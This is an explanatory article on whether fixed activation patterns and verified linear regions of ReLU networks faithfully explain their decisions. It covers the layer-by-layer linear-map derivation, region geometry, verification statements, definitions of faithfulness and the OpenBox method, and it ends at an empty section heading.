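# Fixed activation patterns as explanations: does a verified linear region show why a neural network decided as it did?

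## How fixing the on/off states of neurons makes a network linear

A neural network is a function that turns one list of numbers, such as the pixel values of an image, into another, such as a score for each class the image might belong to. It consists of neurons arranged in layers. Each neuron multiplies the outputs of the previous layer by fixed weights, adds up the results and a constant called its bias, and applies an activation function to the sum z. In a ReLU network, that function is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves a positive sum unchanged and replaces any other sum with zero. A neuron is "on" when z is positive and "off" otherwise. The last layer computes the scores without a ReLU, and the class with the highest score is the network's decision.

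A neural network may have millions of weights, and reading them one by one doesn't explain why the network put an image in one class rather than another. Explainability research looks for a shorter account. Formal verification uses a program called a verifier, which proves a statement about every input in a set or finds a counterexample. In a ReLU network, on any set of inputs that switch the same neurons on and off, the whole network computes one linear function (strictly an affine one, since it includes a constant). A verifier can prove that a neighbourhood of an input lies inside such a set, and some researchers offer the linear function, or the list of on/off states, as an exact explanation of the decision. How much such a proof explains depends on which statement the verifier proved, and the possible statements are easy to confuse without understanding the geometry behind them.

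### What counts as explaining a decision

Researchers use "explanation" to mean several different things. An attribution scores each input feature by its importance to the output, and is often drawn as a heatmap over an image. A surrogate is a simpler model that imitates the network. *Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning* (2026) defines a local surrogate explanation at an input x* as a low-complexity model that makes little error on all inputs within some distance r of x*. A global explanation meets the same two requirements over the whole part of the input space that matters for the task. An explanation can also be a condition that guarantees a given output. In *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks*, Gopinath, Converse and colleagues (2019) search for such conditions on the input or a hidden layer and treat them as formal explanations of why the output holds.

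A region explanation, which is read from a set of inputs with the same on/off states, combines features of attributions, surrogates and preconditions. The weights of the linear function resemble an attribution. The function itself is a surrogate with zero error as long as the on/off states stay the same, and the inequalities that define where they do can serve as a precondition. But the explanation can still be complex. For a 784-pixel image, the function has 784 weights per class, and each hidden neuron adds an inequality.

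### From on/off states to a linear map

An activation pattern is the list of on/off states of all hidden neurons for a given input. It is called a full pattern when contrasted with a partial pattern, which fixes the states of only some hidden neurons. *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees* (2025) describes inputs with identical patterns as following the same computational path. Gopinath and colleagues draw a similar comparison with program analysis, where a path constraint records which branches a program took. The ReLUs are the only branches in the network, so once their states are fixed, the network only multiplies by constants and adds.

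Sudjianto, Knauth and colleagues (2020), in *Unwrapping The Black Box of Deep ReLU Networks*, write the argument out layer by layer. Take a network with two hidden layers, weight matrices W₁, W₂ and W₃, and bias vectors b₁, b₂ and b₃. For an input x, the sums in the first hidden layer are

z₁ = W₁x + b₁,

and the layer's output is h₁ = ReLU(z₁), entry by entry. Now build a diagonal matrix D₁ with a 1 for every neuron that is on and a 0 for every neuron that is off. Multiplying z₁ by D₁ keeps the positive entries and wipes out the rest, which is just what the ReLU does to this input. So

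h₁ = D₁(W₁x + b₁).

The same step works for the second hidden layer, with its own matrix D₂:

h₂ = D₂(W₂h₁ + b₂).

The output is f(x) = W₃h₂ + b₃. Substituting backwards gives

f(x) = W₃D₂W₂D₁W₁ x + (W₃D₂W₂D₁b₁ + W₃D₂b₂ + b₃).

The product in front of x is a single matrix and the bracket is a single vector. Together they form the local linear map. A deeper network adds factors to the product and terms to the bracket, but the form stays the same. The derivation is exact. D₁ and D₂ depend on x only through its activation pattern, so every input with that pattern has the same map.

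If every neuron in some layer is off, that layer's D is zero, which makes the whole product zero. The output is then a constant, and no input feature has any weight. Sudjianto and colleagues call such patterns trivial.

The derivation covers more than plain layered networks. Lim, Urtasun and Yumer (2020) point out in *Hierarchical Verification for Adversarial Robustness* that convolutional layers, batch normalisation and average pooling are linear operations with particular weights. A final softmax, which converts scores to probabilities, does not change which class ranks first. *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions* (2018) extends the description to max-pooling, residual connections and other piecewise linear activations such as leaky ReLU. The derivation does not apply to smooth activation functions like the sigmoid, which have no on and off states.

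### The shape of a region

The activation region of a pattern is the set of all inputs that produce it. For a neuron in the first hidden layer, being on means that a weighted sum of the input features plus a constant is positive. That is one linear inequality, and it cuts the input space in two along a flat border. For a neuron in the second layer the sum is W₂D₁(W₁x + b₁) + b₂ in the relevant row. While the first-layer states hold, this too is linear in x, so the second-layer neuron adds another linear inequality. Going through all the layers gives one inequality per hidden neuron:

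- for a neuron that is on, (weights) · x + constant > 0;
- for a neuron that is off, (weights) · x + constant ≤ 0.

The weights and constants come from the same matrix products as the local linear map, taken only up to the neuron in question. The set of points that satisfy finitely many linear inequalities is a convex polyhedron, which the literature usually calls a polytope even when it is unbounded. Because the set is convex, if two inputs have the same full pattern, so does every input on the line segment between them.

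Gopinath and colleagues prove that a partial pattern defines a convex set if it includes every neuron that feeds into any neuron it lists. A pattern that fixes the whole first layer qualifies. One that fixes only some neurons in the fourth layer generally does not, and the inputs that satisfy it form a union of convex pieces, which may lie far apart. Lim and colleagues fix patterns up to a given layer and describe a nested structure in which the first layer divides the input space with flat borders and each later layer divides every piece again. Across the whole input space, the border of a deeper neuron is a bent surface. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, show that it can bend only where it meets the border of a neuron in an earlier layer.

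Many conceivable patterns never occur. Sudjianto and colleagues build a toy network with two inputs and six hidden neurons, which allows 2⁶ = 64 patterns, but they find only 22 regions. For example, where only the first neuron of the first layer is on, with output z, the four second-layer sums are z − 0.3, z/2 − 0.3, z/3 − 0.3 and z/4 − 0.3. As z grows, they turn positive in that order, so no input there can switch the last two neurons on while the first two are off.

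### A network small enough to work by hand

Gopinath and colleagues use a running example with two inputs, two hidden layers of two neurons each, two output scores and no biases. The first layer computes

N₁₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and N₁₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂).

The second layer computes

N₂₁ = ReLU(0.5 N₁₁ − 0.2 N₁₂) and N₂₂ = ReLU(−0.5 N₁₁ + 0.1 N₁₂).

The scores are y₁ = N₂₁ − N₂₂ for class 1 and y₂ = −N₂₁ + N₂₂ for class 2.

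At the input (1, −1) the first-layer sums are 2 and 0, so N₁₁ = 2 and N₁₂ = 0. The second-layer sums are 1 and −1, so N₂₁ = 1 and N₂₂ = 0. The scores are 1 and −1, so the decision is class 1. The pattern is on, off, on, off. Its four inequalities are x₁ − x₂ > 0, x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0, 0.5(x₁ − x₂) > 0 and −0.5(x₁ − x₂) ≤ 0. The last two follow from the first, so the region is the wedge defined by the first two. On that wedge y₁ = 0.5(x₁ − x₂) and y₂ = −0.5(x₁ − x₂), so the score difference y₁ − y₂ is x₁ − x₂. A region explanation would therefore be that class 1 leads by x₁ − x₂, with weight 1 on the first input, weight −1 on the second and no constant, as long as the first two inequalities hold.

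The network is small enough to list every region. Of the sixteen conceivable patterns, six occur.

| N₁₁, N₁₂, N₂₁, N₂₂ | Where | y₁ − y₂ | Decision | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| on, off, on, off | x₁ − x₂ > 0, x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0 | x₁ − x₂ | class 1 | (0, −1) |
| on, on, on, off | x₁ + x₂ > 0, 0.3x₁ − 0.7x₂ > 0 | 0.6x₁ − 1.4x₂ | class 1 | (1, 0) |
| on, on, off, off | x₁ − x₂ > 0, 0.3x₁ − 0.7x₂ ≤ 0, −0.4x₁ + 0.6x₂ ≤ 0 | 0 | tie | (2, 1) |
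| on, on, off, on | x₁ − x₂ > 0, −0.4x₁ + 0.6x₂ > 0 | 0.8x₁ − 1.2x₂ | class 2 | (4, 3) |
| off, on, off, on | x₁ − x₂ ≤ 0, x₁ + x₂ > 0 | −0.2x₁ − 0.2x₂ | class 2 | (0, 1) |
| off, off, off, off | x₁ − x₂ ≤ 0, x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0 | 0 | tie | (−1, 0) |

The worked input (1, −1) lies on the border of its region because its sum x₁ + x₂ is exactly zero. N₁₂ is off there only because Gopinath and colleagues count a sum of zero as off. Sudjianto and colleagues and Lim and colleagues count zero as on, which gives the same input the pattern on, on, on, off and the local linear map 0.6x₁ − 1.4x₂. Both maps give a score difference of 2 at (1, −1), as they must because the network is continuous, but their weights differ. Somebody who reads the weights as the explanation would conclude that x₁ and x₂ have equal and opposite importance under the first convention, and that x₂ matters more than twice as much as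 x₁ under the second. A sum of exactly zero is unlikely in real data, but an input could easily lie close to a border, where a small change can replace one set of weights with another while barely changing the output.

### Activation regions, linear regions and the trouble with counting

Crossing a border between regions changes the activation pattern but does not always change the linear map. *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman, 2025) gives an example network with inputs x and y and six hidden neurons. The first neuron computes ReLU(x) and passes its output to a single neuron in the next layer, which is off wherever y is negative. There, moving from negative to positive x switches the first neuron on but affects nothing downstream, and the network outputs −y on both sides. An explanation that lists the region's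 inequalities would include x ≤ 0 or x > 0 as a condition, although the output there does not depend on the sign of x.

Neurons can also cancel each other. For example, ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) has two neurons that switch at x = 0, but it equals x everywhere. And when a whole layer is off, the network gives the same constant output whatever the activation pattern of the earlier layers. A maximal linear region, the largest connected set on which the network computes a single linear function, may therefore contain several activation regions, as *Constraining the outputs of ReLU neural networks* (2025) notes. Each activation region lies inside one linear region.

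Hanin and Rolnick prove that for generic weights most activation regions lie in different linear regions, so the numbers of activation regions and linear regions are close. In *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks*, Rolnick and Körding (2019) assume that each activation region is a maximal linear region, though they acknowledge that this fails when every neuron in a layer is off. Under this assumption, if the borders of connected neurons also intersect, then for almost all fully connected networks the borders between regions determine the weights and biases of every hidden layer, up to reordering and rescaling the neurons. A single region, by contrast, gives only one linear function and the limits within which it applies.

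Stargalla and colleagues find six non-equivalent definitions of a linear region in the literature. Two depend on the network's neurons: any activation region, or only those with full dimension, which excludes stray lines and points. The other four depend only on the function that the network computes:

- convex regions, the fewest full-dimensional convex pieces that fit together along shared faces, with one linear function on each;
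- open connected regions, the maximal open connected sets on which the function is linear;
- closed connected regions, the same with closed sets, so that two pieces can join at a single point;
- affine regions, which gather all the places with the same linear function, connected or not.

In the order given here, starting with all activation regions, each definition gives at least as many regions as the next. For the six-neuron network above, the counts are 7, 5, 4, 3, 3 and 3. The two-input network of Gopinath and colleagues has six regions under the first four definitions and five under the last two, because its two tied regions both compute the zero function and touch only at the origin. Stargalla and colleagues trace several small errors in earlier papers to confusion between definitions. One such error is a counting algorithm that does not count the regions its paper defines. The definitions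 based on neurons are the relevant ones for region explanations, because a verifier that fixes on/off states uses them.

Counting a network's linear regions exactly is #P-hard under all six definitions, even with one hidden layer. An efficient algorithm for it would also solve every problem in a large class of counting problems that researchers believe cannot be solved efficiently. With two hidden layers, even deciding whether the network has more than one region, and so is not a single linear function, is NP-complete under the four definitions that depend only on the function the network computes. With three or more hidden layers, even a rough estimate of the number of regions is hard to compute.

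The theoretical maximum number of activation regions grows exponentially with depth, but typical networks have far fewer. For a network with N neurons, n inputs and random weights, Hanin and Rolnick bound the average number of regions per unit of volume by (TN)ⁿ/n!, where T is a constant, N is at least n, and depth does not appear. They also counted regions in two-dimensional slices through the input space of networks trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. The count began near N²/2, about 1,800 for sixty neurons, and changed little over twenty passes through the training data. With hundreds of inputs instead of two, the bound is still enormous. This rules out explaining a network of realistic size by listing all its regions, but a single decision can still be explained, because running the network once on the input reveals its pattern, and the matrix product then gives the map.

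### Three statements a verifier might prove

Claims that a region is "verified" can rest on any of three statements, and they are not interchangeable.

The ball statement is that every input within distance r of x has the same full pattern as x. A verifier can check this by measuring how far x lies from each of the region's borders, and the largest r it can prove is the certified radius. The local linear map is therefore the same throughout the ball, but the predicted class may still change within it.

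A single linear region can contain inputs that the network classifies differently. For example, a network with one input and one hidden neuron might compute f(x) = ReLU(x) − 1 and choose between a positive and a negative class by the sign of f. For every x above zero, the neuron is on and the network computes x − 1. The input 0.5 gives −0.5 and is classified as negative, while the input 2 gives 1 and is classified as positive. A verifier could correctly certify that the ball of radius 0.8 around 0.9 lies inside a single linear region, even though the decision flips within the ball at x = 1. The neuron being on cannot explain why 0.5 is classified as negative, because it is also on for 2. The map x − 1, including its constant, does separate the two inputs. *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023), a survey, describes the general case, in which each linear region divides into smaller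 polyhedra according to which class scores highest.

The full-pattern statement is that every input with a given full pattern gets class c. Inside the region all scores are linear, so a rival class's lead over c is linear too. The verifier can therefore find each rival's maximum lead by linear programming, the standard efficient method for optimising a linear quantity under linear inequalities, with one problem per rival. If every maximum is below zero, the statement holds. Lim and colleagues solve a closely related problem for each rival, finding the distance from x to the nearest point in the region where the rival's score equals that of c. If the problem is infeasible, there is no such point.

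The proof can be very short. Gokavarapu (2025), in *Proof-Carrying PWL Verification for ReLU Networks*, has the solver export a list of non-negative multipliers, one for each inequality of the region, such that the weighted sum of the inequalities gives the claim. Anyone can then check the sum in exact arithmetic without trusting the solver. For the region of (1, −1), class 2 leads by x₂ − x₁, and the inequality x₁ − x₂ > 0 already says that this is negative. The multiplier is 1 for that inequality and 0 for the others. (Linear programs use non-strict inequalities, so a solver would report a maximum of 0, reached on the border x₁ = x₂ that the region itself excludes.)

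*Causal Explanations from the Geometric Properties of ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) uses a similar test to answer "why not class c′?" If some input in the region would get c′, the answer is a comparison of the two classes' scores. Otherwise, the algorithm looks for the nearest region where some input would get c′, measuring distance by the number of neurons whose states differ. The answer is then the constraints that distinguish the two regions. In the two-input network, the class 2 region nearest to the region of (1, −1) is the region of (4, 3), where three of the four neurons have different states.

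Neither statement implies the other. The one-neuron network satisfies the ball statement around 0.9 but violates the full-pattern statement. At (1, −1), the full-pattern statement holds but the ball statement fails. Every input with the pattern on, off, on, off gets class 1, but no ball around (1, −1) fits inside the region because the input lies on its border. The decision is still not fragile, because the neighboring region also gives class 1 and every input closer than about 1.31 to (1, −1) gets the same class.

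The partial-pattern statement is that every input gets class c if it satisfies a pattern that fixes only some neurons. Proving it usually takes more than linear programming, because the k free neurons may be on or off in up to 2ᵏ combinations, each with its own local linear map. *Prophecy* (Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman, 2025) uses a general-purpose solver for neural networks. For each other class, the solver searches for an input that satisfies the pattern and gives that class a higher score than c. Any such input is a counterexample. If the solver proves that none exists, the statement holds against that class. The tool also confines the search to a box around the known inputs that satisfy the pattern, and shrinks the box when a proof fails, so a successful proof may cover only some of the inputs that satisfy the pattern.

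In the two-input network, fixing N₁₁ on and N₁₂ off guarantees class 1, whatever the states of the second-layer neurons. Fixing both first-layer neurons on does not guarantee a class, since (1, 0) and (4, 3) both fit that pattern but get class 1 and class 2 respectively. Fixing N₂₁ on and N₂₂ off also guarantees class 1, across two activation regions. Class 1 leads by x₁ − x₂ in one region and by 0.6x₁ − 1.4x₂ in the other, so the guarantee covers more inputs than any full pattern could, but no single set of weights applies to all of them.

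## What "faithful" means, and the argument that a region explanation is faithful

A verifier can prove a statement about a region, but whether that statement explains the network's decision depends on what an explanation must do. Researchers who use explanations as evidence about a model usually require them to be faithful. They define "faithful" in several ways, and a region explanation meets some of these definitions far more easily than others.

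### Faithfulness, plausibility, fidelity and stability

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation faithful if it accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction. They distinguish this from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. A text generator that learns from human-written explanations can produce plausible accounts of a model's decisions that have no connection with how the model reached them. This could be dangerous in court, where a judge might mistake a plausible explanation of a prediction that a defendant will reoffend for the model's actual reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg also warn against judging faithfulness by how much an explanation helps its users. Suppose a heatmap highlights random content words whenever a model answers correctly and random punctuation whenever it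 is wrong. Users will trust the heatmaps that highlight content words and so make better decisions, even though the highlights don't show how the model reached its answers.

Fidelity is the agreement between the outputs an explanation predicts and the outputs the model gives. It applies when the explanation can compute an output, as a decision tree or a local linear map can. An explanation can match the model's outputs but compute them differently. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, points out that many different algorithms sort a list correctly. He uses the term mechanistic faithfulness for whether a replacement for part of a model works by the same mechanism as the original. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* gives an example from a toy logical model with a known circuit, where an explanation tool can rewrite a chain of several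 steps as a sum of single steps. The rewritten version matches the model's behaviour but hides the chain.

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) therefore separates two standards. Behavioural faithfulness, or fidelity, requires only that the explanation produce the same outputs as the model. Explanatory faithfulness requires the steps of the explanation to match the model's activations closely at each layer. An explanation can also have high fidelity and still miss what makes the model good at its task. *Faithful to What?* (2025) reports linear surrogates that closely mimicked neural networks but lost the networks' predictive gains over simpler models.

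An explanation is stable if it stays the same, or nearly the same, on nearby inputs. Unlike fidelity, stability can be measured by comparing explanations with each other, without comparing them with the model.

### Three assumptions behind tests of faithfulness

Researchers have no agreed record of a network's reasoning to check an explanation against, so they test for properties they expect a faithful explanation to have. Jacovi and Goldberg identify three assumptions behind these tests and leave open whether the assumptions are true.

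The model assumption is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. It implies that an explanation is unfaithful if it leads to different decisions from the model's. A local linear map, with its constant, passes this test everywhere in its region because it matches the network's output exactly there. The assumption also implies that an explanation method is unfaithful if it gives different explanations for two models that make the same decisions. Region explanations can fail this test. For example, the networks ReLU(x) − 1 and ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) − 1, classifying by the sign of their output, both give the positive class exactly when x is above 1. At x = −1, however, the weight is 0 in the one-neuron network, whose neuron is off, and 1 in the two-neuron network, which equals x − 1 everywhere.

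If "the same decisions" means the same scores, the weights pass, except on borders, because they are the slope of the function. The inequalities that bound the region may still differ between networks with identical scores. Some researchers would not count this as a fault. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) starts from the opposite view, that two models can behave identically while relying on radically different mechanisms.

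The prediction assumption is that, on similar inputs, a model makes similar decisions if and only if its reasoning is similar. An explanation method is then unfaithful if it gives different explanations for similar inputs with similar outputs. This cannot happen within a region, where the weights never change, but it does happen at borders, such as near (1, −1) in the two-input network of Gopinath and colleagues. Under the assumption, different decisions should also have different explanations, but the weights can be the same for both even inside a region. In the network ReLU(x) − 1, for example, the decision flips at x = 1 but the weight stays the same.

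Jacovi and Goldberg note that the prediction assumption is better for disproving faithfulness than for proving it. One pair of similar inputs with clashing explanations can disprove it, while a proof would require checking very many inputs, or even all of them. A verifier partly solves this problem, because the ball statement covers infinitely many inputs at once. But the verifier proves only that no clash occurs in the ball, and an explanation can be wrong about the model even when there are no clashes.

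The linearity assumption is that some parts of the input matter more to the model's reasoning than others, and that their contributions are independent. Heatmaps can be faithful in certain circumstances if this assumption holds. Neural networks as a whole generally violate the assumption, but a local linear map satisfies it exactly. If feature i has weight wᵢ, raising the feature by an amount a changes the score by wᵢa, whatever the values of the other features, as long as the input stays in the region.

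### Why stability is not enough

An explanation that gives every feature the same score for every input is perfectly stable, but it carries no information about the model, because it would be the same for any other model. In *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026) measure stability by the average drift Δ of an explanation under small changes, such as input noise, duplicated features or retraining. Their reliability index is 1/(1 + Δ). The uninformative explanation never drifts, so Δ is 0 and it gets the highest possible score, 1. Sengupta and colleagues intend the index to complement measures of faithfulness. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) warns that naively minimising an explanation's sensitivity to changes leads to a constant and trivial explanation.

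*Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) defines when an explanation is trivial. Knowing the model's output at an input already rules out every function that gives a different output there, and an explanation is trivial if it rules out no others. By this definition, every explanation that ignores the model is trivial, however stable it is. An explanation that only repeats the output is also trivial, and Günther and colleagues describe it as perfectly faithful but useless.

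A region explanation isn't trivial, since its weights rule out every function with a different slope at that input. But proving only that an explanation is constant in a ball does not distinguish the local linear map from the uninformative explanation, which is constant in a ball of any size.

*On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) measures how badly an explanation mispredicts changes in the model's score, in the worst case over small shifts of the input. If the explanation is much more sensitive than the model, this error cannot fall below a bound that depends on the difference between their sensitivities. A very unstable explanation of a stable model must therefore be inaccurate for some nearby input, but no such result lets us infer accuracy from stability.

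### Testing a definite claim

Tests of faithfulness often disagree. *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (Chan, Kong and Liang, 2022) compared six of them on text classifiers. In one example, four methods each scored the words of a sentence from a film review by importance. One test deletes the words in order, starting with the highest-scoring, and counts how many deletions it takes to flip the decision. By this test, the scores from LIME, one of the four methods, were the most faithful. They were the least faithful by another test, which checks whether the top-scoring words are enough to keep the prediction.

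In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) argue that such disagreements arise because the general requirement is incomplete. Faithfulness is a form of accuracy, and only a definite claim can be accurate. A list of weights is not a definite claim by itself, because people can read it as a prediction of how the score will change, a ranking of the features, or a selection of the few that matter. Anyone designing a test must choose which claim to examine, which other inputs to compare with the original, and how to combine the results.

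For a region explanation, the most natural claim is that the weights predict changes in the score. Explanation infidelity, one of the measures that Shanklin and colleagues analyse, tests this directly:

infidelity = average of (φ · I − [s(x) − s(x − I)])²

Here φ is the list of weights, s is the model's score, and I is a random change that the test subtracts from the input x. If x − I always stays in the region, then s(x) − s(x − I) = (w · x + b) − (w · (x − I) + b) = w · I, where w and b are the weights and constant of the local linear map. Setting φ = w therefore makes the infidelity zero.

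The result depends on which changes are tested. In the two-input network, class 1 leads by 3 at (1, −2), where the weights are 1 and −1. Setting x₁ to zero gives (0, −2), which is in the same region, and the lead falls by 1, as the weights predict. Setting x₂ to zero gives (1, 0), which is in a different region, and the lead falls by 2.4 instead of the predicted 2. The infidelity over these two deletions is 0.08. Many tests of faithfulness delete features, which is a large change and may move the input out of its region.

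Several other recent definitions also tie faithfulness to a checkable claim:

- *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) requires a faithful explanation to help an observer predict the model's behaviour on related inputs. A region explanation with its constant and inequalities meets this standard perfectly inside the region, where the observer can calculate the output.
- *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) requires an attribution to predict the effects of interventions within a set tolerance. The interventions must also be ones that the model's training prepared it for, which would exclude deletions that produce inputs unlike anything in training.
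- *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (2026) asks that running the model should settle whether the explanation's central statement is true, and does not demand a complete account of the mechanism. One run can check the local linear map's prediction for one input. A statement about every input in a region needs a proof.
- *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* (2025), which concerns networks that classify graphs, requires an explanation to be both sufficient and necessary for the prediction. An activation pattern often fails a comparable test. The pattern of (1, −2) is sufficient for class 1, but it isn't necessary, since (1, 0) gets class 1 with another pattern.

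### The argument in four premises

Some researchers argue that explanations of this kind are faithful or exact. Chu, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks*, convert a network into a mathematically equivalent set of linear classifiers and interpret each by the features that dominate its prediction. *Causal Explanations from the Geometric Properties of ReLU Neural Networks* describes explanations from an earlier method, which works out all of a network's regions, as "exact", meaning that they represent the network's behaviour with 100% accuracy. *SIC* (2025) defends a similar position for B-cos networks, which multiply each input by a matrix that depends on the input. It argues that the matrix is effectively fixed while one explains a single input.

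Applied to region explanations, the argument has four premises:

1. On the activation region of an input, the network equals one affine function.
2. The weights of an affine function explain its outputs.
3. An explanation that is exact and constant on the region reflects how the network decides there.
4. The nearby inputs of interest lie in the region.

Therefore, the region explanation is a faithful explanation of the decision, both for the input and for the nearby inputs of interest.

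**Premise 1 is a theorem** that follows from the layer-by-layer derivation. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) states it as a representation theorem, with formulas for both the weights and the constant. It holds for every ReLU network and every activation region, so it doesn't need to be verified for each network.

Premise 2 is a claim about explanation, and it has some formal support. Günther and colleagues show that someone who already knows a function is affine can determine it completely from its weights and its output at one point. Lobet and Chiaromonte (2026), in *Aligned explanations in neural networks*, also treat linear models as the standard example of a readable model, because the prediction comes directly from weighted features. But they require that the weights belong to the model itself, construct the prediction through simple operations, and apply to features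 that people can interpret.

By these standards, the weights of a local linear map are doubtful as an explanation. They are the gradient of the score, the rate at which it changes with each feature. Lobet and Chiaromonte regard gradients as by-products of a network's computation that do not construct its predictions. The features may be a problem too, because a single pixel means little to a person.

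Lobet and Chiaromonte also built networks that do construct their predictions from weights, by computing a weight for every pixel, multiplying each pixel by its weight and adding up the results. One version classified synthetic images accurately, but its weights picked out the relevant parts of the images hardly better than chance. This is evidence that weights can produce a prediction without showing a person what in the image mattered. It is weaker evidence that the weights were unfaithful, because the test compared them with the correct parts of the image, and Jacovi and Goldberg warn that comparisons with correct answers push an evaluation towards measuring plausibility.

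**Premise 3 is a further claim about explanation**, and the argument depends mostly on it. The theorem establishes what function the network equals on the region, while premise 3 concerns how the network decides. Under the model assumption, knowing the function is enough, because models with the same outputs have the same reasoning. It is not enough under the standard of explanatory faithfulness, because the single matrix of a local linear map has no intermediate steps to compare with the network's layers. The unmultiplied product W₃D₂W₂D₁W₁, together with its biases, has intermediate steps that match the network's activations exactly. But it is the original network with each ReLU replaced by a fixed switch, so it is hardly easier to understand. The defence of B-cos explanations is similarly incomplete, since treating the matrix as fixed leaves out how the network arrived at it.

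**Premise 4 can be checked by measurement** once someone has decided which inputs are of interest. Those inputs may lie far outside the certified radius. For example, lenders in the United States who refuse credit must tell the applicant the principal reasons. Shanklin and colleagues analyse a procedure from researchers at Wells Fargo that finds those reasons by comparing the applicant with a reference profile that the model approves. A certified ball around the applicant may be much too small to contain that profile. The region explanation would then be exact for small changes to the application but might be wrong about what makes the difference between refusal and approval.

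### Faithfulness by degree and by region

Jacovi and Goldberg consider strict faithfulness practically unattainable. An explanation approximates the model's reasoning, so it loses information and will deviate from that reasoning on some inputs. They call for researchers to grade faithfulness instead, by asking for which models and tasks a method is faithful enough to be useful, or for which parts of the input space, down to neighbourhoods of similar inputs or even single inputs. A method that isn't faithful everywhere could then still be used where it is faithful enough.

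Region explanations fare best when we grade faithfulness by parts of the input space. The jump in weights at a region's border then doesn't count against the explanation, because it makes no claim beyond that border. Inside the region, the local linear map reproduces the outputs exactly and omits only information about the intermediate steps. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* notes that a gradient explanation is completely faithful only where the model has no curvature, and a ReLU network has none inside an activation region.

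The best formal support comes from Günther and colleagues. They call an explanation informative if the set of functions still possible after it is less able to fit random labels than the set possible before. The gradient at a single point is not informative about differentiable functions in general, because the function could bend sharply right next to that point. If gradients are bounded overall, it becomes informative when it comes with a guarantee that, within a radius r, the gradient changes by no more than δ times the distance between inputs. A certified radius supplies such an r, because the gradient is constant within it and the condition therefore holds for any positive δ. The theorem covers differentiable functions, so it does not strictly apply to ReLU networks, which have kinks at the borders between linear regions. The reasoning still carries over, because the certificate rules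 out functions that bend inside the ball. Attaching a radius to the uninformative explanation would add nothing, because that explanation is constant for every function.

Lee and colleagues argue more broadly that looking for interpretations that stay valid under changes should help researchers find causally faithful ones, meaning those that accurately reflect the model's reasoning. They imagine a translation model whose training data includes male doctors but no female doctors and no men who aren't doctors. A neuron that makes the model choose a masculine word in Spanish might respond to "doctor", which would suggest bias, or to "male", which would not. Both readings fit the training data, and only inputs outside it, such as a sentence about a man who isn't a doctor, can tell them apart. Lee and colleagues therefore treat reproducibility as necessary but not sufficient, and also require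 an interpretation to predict what happens under new conditions. A certified radius guarantees robustness only against changes inside the ball, so if two accounts of a network agree throughout the ball and differ beyond it, the certificate cannot show which is right.

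## Methods that read an exact explanation from the region

A program can read the local linear map from a network's weights after running the network once, and the map reproduces the network's output exactly. The best-known explanation methods, LIME and SHAP, only give estimates. LIME runs the network on many randomly altered versions of an input and fits a simple linear model to the results. SHAP uses Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players, to estimate how far each feature moves the output from an average. Both usually rely on sampling, so two runs can give different answers. Tools that read activation regions avoid the error and the randomness, which is the best argument for them.

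### OpenBox and its two requirements

Chu and colleagues made this argument early, with a method called OpenBox. They set two requirements. An interpretation is exact if it comes from a model that is mathematically equivalent to the network, and consistent if similar inputs get similar interpretations. For a single input they write the network in closed form as

F(x) = softmax(Ŵx + b̂),

where Ŵ and b̂ are the weights and constant of the local linear map. Row i of Ŵ holds the "decision features" of class i, which people can read like the weights of a logistic regression. To explain why the input falls in its region, OpenBox adds the weights of the inequalities that bound the region, leaving out any that the others already imply.

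OpenBox goes through the training data and stores a linear map for each new activation pattern, so it doesn't need to list every region. It adds a map later if a new input has a pattern it hasn't stored. For a network of fixed size, the computation grows in proportion to the number of training inputs times the number of features.

Chu and colleagues tested OpenBox on networks with hidden layers of eight and two neurons. One task was to tell ankle boots from bags, and another was to tell coats from pullovers, in 784-pixel images from Fashion-MNIST. They compared OpenBox with LIME on 600 test images per task because LIME could not process the full set in 24 hours. OpenBox's probabilities matched the network's on every image. LIME's did not, especially for coats and pullovers, and some fell outside the range from 0 to 1. This test checks whether a method reproduces the network's outputs. OpenBox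 is proven to do so, so only a programming error could have made it fail.

The consistency test compared the weights for each image with those for its nearest neighbour. OpenBox's weights pointed in exactly the same direction for about half the images, and they were more consistent than LIME's throughout. The theorem guarantees identical weights only for neighbours in the same region, so OpenBox meets the second requirement only within each region.

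Chu and colleagues also tested whether the output depends on the highest-weighted pixels under large changes, which the theorem does not settle. They set these pixels to zero and measured how much the network's probability changed. Deleting the pixels chosen by OpenBox changed the probability more, and flipped more decisions, than deleting those chosen by LIME. This is evidence that OpenBox's weights identify pixels that the output depends on, even when the change is as large as deletion.

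The networks in that experiment were an unusually favourable case, however. Chu and colleagues had trained them with constraints that keep weights non-negative and mostly near zero. A single region held 7,988 of the 8,000 training images of boots and bags (3,991 boots and 3,997 bags), so the network was almost a linear classifier on these data. The activation pattern therefore gives almost no information about the class, and nearly all of the separation between boots and bags comes from the linear map.

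### How many inputs share an explanation

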